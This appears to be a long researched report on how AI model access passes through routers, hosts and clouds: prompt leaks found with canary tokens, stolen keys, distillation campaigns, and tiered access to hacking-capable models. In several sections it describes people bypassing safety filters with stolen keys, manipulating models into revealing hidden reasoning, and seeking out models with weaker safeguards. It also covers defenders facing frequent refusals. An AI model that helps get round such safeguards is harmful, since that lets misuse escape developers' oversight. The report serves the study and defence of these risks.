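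The service that receives a prompt may forward it to others. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* describes how a team traced where prompts went next. When a request fails, the error message may contain another company's error message, which reveals a supplier further along the route. The team also included images in prompts and noted which machines fetched them. They mapped roughly 2,000 routes with these methods, and hundreds included a system they could not identify.

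### Three breached hosts

Attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. Constantin dates the earliest breach to mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. The hosts were processing real customers' requests at the same time, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

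The attackers tested some keys within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to AWS. UA.News reports that they looked for stored files and passwords, tried to create new users so they could return later, and tried to switch on models in Amazon Bedrock. A privacy failure can therefore lead to misuse, because a key leaked from one AI service can give a thief access to a frontier model on another. On 1 November, the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI tool for finding security weaknesses.

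Moore noticed that the host had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached the model, and concluded that the attackers were copying data where requests enter the host's systems. Zero data retention doesn't protect against this, because the attackers take the prompt before the host has processed it.

### Resellers and their logs

Several resellers on an AI marketplace could also read and keep customers' prompts without a break-in, using ordinary logging features, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. To find which resellers were responsible for leaks, Moore sent identical requests containing secrets to the same model through different resellers and watched which routes led to someone using the secrets. Because the model was the same each time, differences between routes pointed to the reseller.

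Under30CEO notes that some marketplaces send traffic to the lowest bidder. A reseller that can also profit from customers' prompts can afford to bid lower than an honest one, so choosing by price may steer customers towards less trustworthy resellers.

An unrelated case suggests how valuable such logs can be. In September, the security researcher Chaofan Shou reported that he had obtained about six terabytes of session records from a Chinese router, some involving Claude, and found working credentials in them. The Russian article *Исследователь купил 6 ТБ данных Anthropic Claude с китайского LLM-маршрутизатора* (2026) lists Xiaomi, Huawei and Chinese government bodies among the organisations whose systems the credentials could access. This is Shou's own account, but it is consistent with what Moore found. A programmer's agent sends passwords and keys to the model as it works, so a router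 that logs everything collects them.

### Links that opened in Singapore

The third group of findings concerned privacy settings, which did not prevent a Chinese AI developer's systems from opening secret links in requests sent to its models. Moore found that the systems had opened links from more than half of the requests sent between July and October. UA.News puts the share at about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The settings are very unlikely to have caused the higher share, which may reflect the routes those requests took.

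Dragos did not name the developer at first, but Moore later identified it to Reuters as MiniMax. The Standard carried the Reuters report as *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. An internet connection in Singapore had repeatedly opened the links two to three days after Dragos sent them. This happened only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran MiniMax's published weights on their machines. Since the weights were the same in both cases, this is good evidence that the leak was in the service.

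MiniMax said its security system had collected links from messages and opened some automatically to check for threats. It denied keeping full conversations, and said it had deleted the stored links and stopped the practice. This explanation is plausible for the Singapore traffic, since many companies scan links for malicious software. But a scanner still has to extract and store part of a prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a customer's request that nobody store it.

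BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns* notes that MiniMax's statement also didn't address two events. One link turned up weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a workplace messaging service, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Someone also tried to download private collections of code mentioned in the prompts, after the link-opening had apparently stopped on 22 October. The article adds that nobody has established who made the download attempts or whether they succeeded.

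Some of these customers thought they were dealing with an American company. Atlas Cloud, a US host, sold access to MiniMax's models and forwarded customers' requests to MiniMax. It had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep the data out of China. After the findings, it stopped forwarding requests and told customers to treat any secrets they had sent to three of the models as exposed.

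### What canaries can and cannot measure

A canary token gives few false alarms, because a key that exists in only one prompt is very unlikely to turn up in AWS by accident. But it misses many breaches, because someone who copies a merger plan or a patient's history without touching the links leaves no trace, and neither does a thief who suspects the keys are bait. The three breaches are therefore a minimum for the services Dragos tested.

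The study also does not justify concluding that most AI companies leak conversations. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* notes that it does not show that every provider discloses them. The two million prompts are not a random sample of the world's AI traffic, so the results cannot be used to calculate an average risk per prompt.

Most of the detail comes from Dragos, but other companies have confirmed parts of it. MiniMax admitted that its system opened links, and Atlas Cloud said this matched its own findings.

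### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter published its response on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It had removed three providers, withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints and notified all customers who might be affected. Some of the 125 belonged to providers the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter added others as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

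Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three removed providers, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. They may not be the same three that attackers breached. Other lists of companies have since circulated, but they do not identify the removed providers. OpenRouter links to notices from three hosts, Novita, Phala and Together AI, but does not connect them with the removals. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* names Atlas Cloud, Novita, StreamLake and OpenRouter as routes by which prompts reached MiniMax.

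Together's notice concerns prompts that leaked in June and July. Dragos began its experiment in July, so its canaries could not have caught the whole leak. OpenRouter says that not every affected provider has published a notice.

The removals show how much influence a gateway can have over hosts. In the days after Dragos published, OpenRouter cut off three hosts and told the others they must provide assurances and pass validation to regain zero-retention status. OpenRouter is also adapting Dragos's method to run continuously and checking network paths for hosts that secretly forward requests to someone else. These are sensible steps, but OpenRouter had been offering customers those 125 endpoints as zero-retention services until an outsider tested them. OpenRouter now has to judge its own suppliers while earning money from the traffic it sends them.

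### Shorter chains and sealed hardware

Every company that can read a prompt adds another place where it can leak. In an invented example, if each company had a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, and the breaches were independent, a prompt that passed through four companies would face a risk of nearly 8%. For this reason, Moore advises customers to run models on their own machines where possible, and otherwise to buy directly from a major provider. Customers who need a router can choose the hosts themselves instead of accepting the default pool, and can filter out passwords before sending anything.

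This advice would also send more business to the largest developers and clouds, which already control most access. Using a large provider removes only some of the risk, because it still keeps logs, as the retention terms for the strongest models now require. Those logs are useful to thieves for the same reason they are useful to investigators.

A technical remedy called hardware attestation could make some promises checkable. Cai and co-authors looked at it as an answer to model substitution. Certain chips can run software in a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, that even the owner of the machine can't normally look into. It works roughly like this:

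1. The chip hashes the software and weights that the host has loaded, so any change to them gives a different code.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the one that the developer published.
4. If they match, the customer encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed area can read it.

With the whole chain set up this way, a host could not swap GLM for GPT-5 without changing the hash. An attacker positioned where traffic enters the host's systems, like the one Moore detected in October, would copy only encrypted text. This setup is much stronger than a statistical test because it doesn't depend on detecting cheating in a sample of answers.

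The hash must cover the weights as well as the software, and for a closed model the customer must trust the developer to publish the correct hash. The customer must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into sealed areas of chips before. A gateway that needs to read prompts to choose a model would have to run in sealed hardware too. Shadow APIs are unlikely to adopt any of this because it would reveal which model they run.

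Sealing the prompt would also hide it from anyone looking for misuse. A host could run a classifier inside the sealed area and release only a warning, much as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does with logs that the customer keeps. But an investigator would need the customer's permission to read the flagged conversation, or a means of access that the customer knew about and accepted.

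## What developers report about misuse through intermediaries

Researchers can't see what other people ask a model to do, so most public evidence of misuse through intermediaries comes from the companies that run the models. Their blog posts, threat reports and one lawsuit describe thieves who used stolen keys to resell access, and AI companies that used fake accounts to copy a competitor's model.

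### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make illicit images on Azure OpenAI, the cloud service through which it sold OpenAI's models. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft revoked the group's access, sued ten unidentified people that December, and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on.

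Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Information Security Buzz describes three tiers: creators who wrote the tools, providers who distributed them, and users who made the images. The group also resold access to the AI services it had broken into.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleges that the group combined stolen keys with software for bypassing Azure's safety filters, and that users made thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent. Some of the software was a relay, which works much like a gateway but uses other people's keys. Some relays also worked with Google's cloud and several other companies' AI services, so Microsoft could not have stopped the group by protecting Azure alone.

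The complaint lists seven end users. Four allegedly made prohibited images. The other three allegedly gained access unlawfully but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules, so a content filter would not have caught them. These allegations are more specific than most threat reports, and the defendants can contest them in court.

A stolen key can also help a thief attack other companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes hackers thought to belong to the extortion group ShinyHunters. They stole a victim's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

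### Copying Claude through fake accounts

Distillation requires many answers from the model being copied, and a company that the developer won't sell to can get them through a reseller. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, did this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer.

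The resellers spread their accounts across Anthropic's own API and third-party clouds and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. It mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. A request for expert data analysis is harmless on its own, but it looks suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. To work out who was responsible, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic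 to it within 24 hours.

By September, Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
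| Zhipu | None reported | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | |
| SenseTime | None reported | No count given | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of the September total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. The figures also cover different periods, so the table doesn't reliably show which company did the most in a typical week.

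Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also used Claude to answer their own customers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. It saved at least some of the answers for training. Customers who had chosen a Chinese model unknowingly got an American one, whereas the audit of shadow APIs found cheap models apparently sold under the names of expensive ones.

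Anthropic received prompts from people who had never chosen to deal with it. One user, who the company thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another user, an engineer, revealed working credentials from several large Chinese companies.

A company can also distil a model without sending it any requests. Data vendors sold SenseTime conversations with Claude that intermediaries had recorded while handling customers' traffic. Anthropic also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and does not disclose its owner. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect conversations for training. That is plausible, but MiniMax might just have wanted to make money by selling models that its customers could not buy officially.

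When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together. It also blocks requests that its classifiers flag as distillation, and shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text because the full text is more useful for training another model.

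### OpenAI's account of July 2026

On 23 July 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that distillation had a technical solution, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Over the next two days, OpenAI received 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that followed a pattern for extracting its models' hidden reasoning. Each user sent only about four requests on average, so a per-user limit would hardly have affected them.

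These numbers come from The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. It reports that OpenAI then found similar prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July. It banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its sign-up checks and closed one of the routes to the hidden reasoning.

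OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, says that the operators manipulated the models into repeating reasoning that users are not supposed to see, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI linked a core group of accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether everyone involved was working together. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI did not say how often the attempts succeeded, which models they targeted, or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

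Some of the traffic came through other companies' services, so OpenAI needed those companies' help to shut down the accounts. It also plans to extend the protections on its own products to models hosted by partners.

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a big improvement, though OpenAI designed both the attacks and the defences. Hiding the reasoning also does not protect the answers, which paying customers must be able to read.

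OpenAI was still acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

### Where a customer is and who owns it

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). A rule based only on location would let a Chinese company buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

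The version of Anthropic's policy in force since 12 November 2026 covers organisations incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, as well as those owned or controlled from one. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic called this a clarification of its existing policy.

Control matters because ownership can pass through several companies. In a hypothetical case, a Chinese company owns 70% of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns 60% of an app maker in Singapore. The Chinese company's indirect stake in the app maker is 42% (70% × 60%), which is less than half. The rule still excludes the app maker because the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the app maker.

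A company must know who its customer is to apply the rule, and resale hides this. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's relay network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic also describes a bird flu researcher in an unsupported region who used Claude for several weeks through rented servers in the United States. A stolen key is even harder to detect because the account belongs to an eligible company.

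Anthropic also investigated an account used to help write a grant application for poxvirus research, and found that it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Asking the account holder for a passport would have identified the reseller but revealed nothing about the person writing the application.

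The cloud or gateway that opens a customer's account has to do most of the checking. A cloud that sells Claude needs to ask a business customer where it is incorporated and who ultimately controls it, and to ask again if the company changes hands. A gateway needs to do the same for its business customers, and to find out which of them resell access. Both also need to watch for accounts that behave like resellers, for example by serving many unrelated users when the customer claims to be a small software firm.

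Anthropic can require users of its own services to prove their identity if an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or appears to operate from an unsupported country, and it bans those who don't. Identity checks are less useful for finding out who owns a company. MiniMax's shell company has no obvious link to its parent, so a gateway employee checking its registration form would probably miss the connection.

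### What developers tell each other

A reseller banned by one company can move to another, so developers benefit from sharing information. Much of this happens through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect distillation. OpenAI later shared its findings about the July campaign with the Forum and government channels, according to Infobae.

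The companies also exchange information directly. Anthropic sends other developers and cloud providers technical indicators, such as details of suspicious accounts and networks. It investigated one Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio reached Claude through Chinese resellers and used other companies' models for different jobs. Anthropic told those companies what it had found, and told Apple and Google how the apps got past their app store reviews.

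The studio's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges to users. A developer that supplied only the pictures would have had even less evidence of the misuse.

Zhipu's conduct, as Anthropic describes it, is another good argument for sharing. Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of a leading American model and tried Claude Fable first. When Fable's safeguards hindered them, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's top model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A warning from Anthropic could help the other company strengthen its safeguards.

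Outside researchers can warn several companies at once. Tom's Hardware describes a paper, dated 10 August, by researchers who extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July. They reported the weakness to all three companies, and the same attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the report.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one developer wrongly lists an internet address or a payment card as part of a fraudulent network, an honest customer could lose access to several companies' models without knowing which company made the error.

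### What the reports leave out

A count of detected misuse is weak evidence of how common misuse is. If a developer reports 100 campaigns, it may have caught half of 200 or a tenth of 1,000. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI estimates how many campaigns it missed, or how many honest users it banned by mistake. Anthropic says it chose its September cases because they were notable and new, so they are not typical.

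The companies are likely to miss more misuse on some channels than on others. Anthropic ordinarily receives no prompts from Bedrock, so its totals may leave out much of what resellers did there. OpenAI has the same problem with its models Microsoft runs.

Large totals can also overstate the copying that took place. Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of Claude's answers to serve customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them for training. Anthropic does not separate these uses in its totals. The totals don't measure how much any Chinese model improved as a result.

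The accused companies have said little that helps settle the facts. None of the three companies Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed published its article. In July, Moonshot denied that distillation had produced its Kimi K3 model, according to Tom's Hardware. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions a White House claim that Moonshot had distilled Fable, but Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign names only Opus models.

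Several other sources support the general picture. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's staff had used disguised third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say that six Chinese companies have been illicitly distilling American models for almost two years, according to Punto Informatico's *Distillazione non autorizzata*. The agencies may have relied partly on what the developers told them, and the developers all compete with the accused. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI each traced similar activity on their own systems to Moonshot. Large campaigns very likely took place, but outsiders have less reason to trust the exact totals or every claim about motive.

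### A safety problem or a commercial one

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) makes the same safety argument as OpenAI, that a distilled model can have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic adds that once a company publishes a distilled model's weights, no government can control the model's abilities. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation could help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied conversations contained little about either subject.

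OpenAI tested part of this argument. It trained two copies of a student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive security. One copy saw the stronger model's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what ordinary users see, including summaries. At first, the copy with the exact reasoning generally did better on hacking tests. After further training, it stayed ahead at the largest computing budget tested but did worse at smaller ones, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). This is modest evidence for hiding the reasoning. It doesn't show how much danger distillation adds overall, because both students learned from the stronger model.

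Developers have an equally clear commercial motive to prevent copying. A competitor that copies a model avoids much of the cost of developing it, then competes for the same customers. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reports that Google described the people trying to clone its Gemini model as "commercially motivated". OpenAI's ban on training competing systems even forbids customers to use its models to score or rank such a system's training data. If the ban were only for safety, it would depend on how dangerous the new model was, regardless of whether it competed with ChatGPT.

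Distillation is also a normal way to build AI models, and Anthropic acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Using fake accounts and stolen cards is fraud whatever the purpose, but a paying customer who trains a small model on a few thousand answers is much harder to condemn on safety grounds.

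Anthropic has another interest in the debate because it supports limits on chip exports to China. It argues that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends significantly on copying and so does not show that the limits have failed. The argument could be right, but the number of copied exchanges is not evidence enough to establish it. The view that distillation threatens national security has nevertheless won political support. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill to identify and punish those responsible, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

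Distillation is both a safety problem and a commercial one, and the balance depends on what is copied. Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills is a serious safety concern, while copying a model's polite customer-service style mostly hurts the developer's sales. The safety risk also depends on whether distillation gives a company dangerous abilities that it would otherwise have lacked or acquired much later. A ban on distillation would not stop a company from developing the same abilities independently and releasing them without safeguards, which would be just as dangerous.

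## How control over channels decides who gets a model first

A developer that sells through other companies has to decide which of them get each new model, when, and with what safeguards. Until April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft settled much of this on commercial grounds. Safety then became a bigger factor, because the strongest models of 2026 were very good at finding software flaws, a skill that can be used to repair a bank's systems or to break into them. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to give defenders access before attackers, but they chose the defenders in different ways.

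### The end of Microsoft's exclusive rights

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider in 2023. The companies dropped that exclusivity in January 2025 but kept their terms for OpenAI's API, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). A company that ran its systems on Amazon could therefore buy GPT from OpenAI or through Azure, but not through Amazon's Bedrock. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, complained in an April memo that the partnership limited OpenAI's reach among businesses, according to Index.vn.

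On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's summary (2026), the new terms let Microsoft keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. New products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this lets another cloud go first only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support them. But the summary sets no minimum gap between Azure's release and the others, so Microsoft's lead could be very short.

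Amazon announced a limited preview of OpenAI's models on Bedrock the next day. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and the coding agent Codex became generally available there on 1 June, at the same prices that OpenAI charges, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). The GPT-5.6 models followed on 9 July. Customers can count what they spend on OpenAI's models towards their existing commitments to AWS (Amazon, 2026). This could matter more than any difference between the models to a company that has already promised Amazon millions of dollars.

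Exclusive deals still exist. Index.vn reports that Amazon agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and that AWS became the only outside cloud to distribute a new OpenAI platform for businesses. The end of Microsoft's exclusivity gave customers more choice, but it also made OpenAI rely on another company for enforcement. Any condition OpenAI attaches to a model now has to work on Amazon's machines as well as on Microsoft's and its own.

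### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

According to Anthropic, the launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model.

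Partners could use the model through Amazon Bedrock only in the Northern Virginia region, and only if their organisation was on an allow-list. AWS account teams would contact customers on the list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). AWS said that it and Anthropic were releasing the model cautiously, giving priority to companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software. In Glasswing, Amazon used the model on its own software, supplied it to other partners, and helped to present the policy on who should get it first.

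On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic had worked for several weeks with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included operators of power, water, healthcare and telecommunications systems, which had not been represented before, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

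Security requirements make sense because an allow-list names organisations, while the people who hold the passwords may be employees or contractors. In April there were claims that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. If so, they got around the vetting by using someone else's access. This would be less serious than stealing the weights, because Anthropic could still close the account, but the outsiders might already have found flaws they could exploit without the model.

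### One model, two levels of safeguards

In June Anthropic released one model as two products: Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards and is on general sale, and Mythos 5, which is only for approved partners. Anthropic had kept the earlier Mythos Preview off general sale because it was good at hacking, so even an accountant who wanted help with a spreadsheet had to wait. The split lets Anthropic sell the accountant a model that is just as good at spreadsheets while still vetting people who want help with hacking.

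A cloud can also enforce access limits easily when a model is a separate product. Bedrock only has to check whether an account may use the model named in the request, without judging the prompt. Approved customers buy the model in the ordinary way. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* lists the options as paying per token, paying extra for faster answers, or reserving capacity.

The weakness is that Fable's safeguards have to hold against everyone, because anyone who gets past them could have something close to Mythos 5 without being vetted. The safeguards will also block some honest security researchers and biologists, who then have to apply for Mythos 5 or use another model. Anthropic can loosen the safeguards to help them, but this would also help anyone with a Fable account who wants to misuse the model.

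### OpenAI's tiers for security work

OpenAI started with a larger group. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity automatically and face fewer refusals when they asked for help with security work. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code.

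Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them, and contrasted it with Anthropic's approach. OpenAI reasoned that the risk depends on the user as well as the model. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it argued that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time.

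In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. The leading models had often been refusing requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue gave them GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model at the time, without the filters that normally screen requests about hacking. Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained specifically for security work.

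OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its filters on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model. Daybreak Blue made little difference because it removes the filters around the model but not the refusals the model learned in training. OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test covered the riskiest requests, so it is weak evidence about routine tasks such as reviewing code, where the filters may be the main obstacle.

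At that point, approval for Red mainly gave users access to a model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, that refused fewer requests than Sol but was not always more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Sol with Daybreak Blue did best on ExploitBench, a harder test of the same kind, under the standard step limit. GPT-5.6-Cyber also scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports.

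OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, as of 30 November, sets out which models each tier can use.

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any customer | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Approved businesses and similar organisations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
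| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

In August OpenAI said both tiers were available to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November individuals could apply only for Blue, though OpenAI said some might have Red as an exception. An independent researcher who proves her identity can therefore get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra.

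### Identity checks and locked projects

OpenAI requires defenders with greater access to protect their accounts against phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password. A one-time identity check does little good if a thief later takes over the account. From 1 September, individual members of Daybreak had to use a hardware security key, a small device that confirms each login.

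The checks for GPT-6 Cyber go further. An organisation that wants to use it through OpenAI's API has to go through roughly these steps:

1. An administrator applies for Daybreak. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security expertise and the work it plans to do.
2. OpenAI approves the organisation for Red, then separately for GPT-6 Cyber, and verifies its security arrangements.
3. The organisation switches on Daybreak Red for a particular project, separate from its default one.
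4. Staff send requests with that project's API key, from an internet address on an approved list.
5. If the project uses zero data retention, the organisation also sets up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's automated check for patterns across requests.

The fourth step would have hindered thieves like Storm-2139's members, who could use stolen Azure keys from their own computers. A thief who copied a GPT-6 Cyber key would also have to send requests from one of the customer's approved addresses. The thief could still do that after breaking into the customer's network, but that is much harder than copying a key from a public website.

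OpenAI also forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access, forwarding requests for others or building Daybreak into a product for outside users. These terms prevent a gateway like OpenRouter from offering Daybreak to its customers, though it can sell ordinary GPT models with OpenAI's approval. For the riskiest capabilities, OpenAI has cut out most intermediaries and kept only the channels where it can approve each organisation itself.

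### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August after tests of its hacking abilities. It released the model on 3 September as its first at the Critical level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber features for a small group of trusted testers. On 8 September, five days after the first release, Amazon announced general availability on Bedrock. Astra's early users therefore had very little time to fix anything before other customers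 got the model. Most of the protection came from the requests that the other customers' version would refuse.

Some of these refusals depend on the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, refusing a wider range of their requests that could serve good or bad purposes. This is less drastic than closing an account, so OpenAI can do it on weaker evidence. When requests come through a gateway, this extra caution works only if the gateway sends safety identifiers.

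Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. By then all three of the largest American developers had held back a leading model, or part of one, from most customers at launch.

OpenAI followed Astra with GPT-6 Cyber in early November, also at the Critical level. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI said the new model beat Astra on most security tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing. Customers approved for the top tier now get a model that is more skilled as well as less likely to refuse. GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected Daybreak Red customers, through OpenAI's own API and Codex.

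### What OpenAI offers where it sees less

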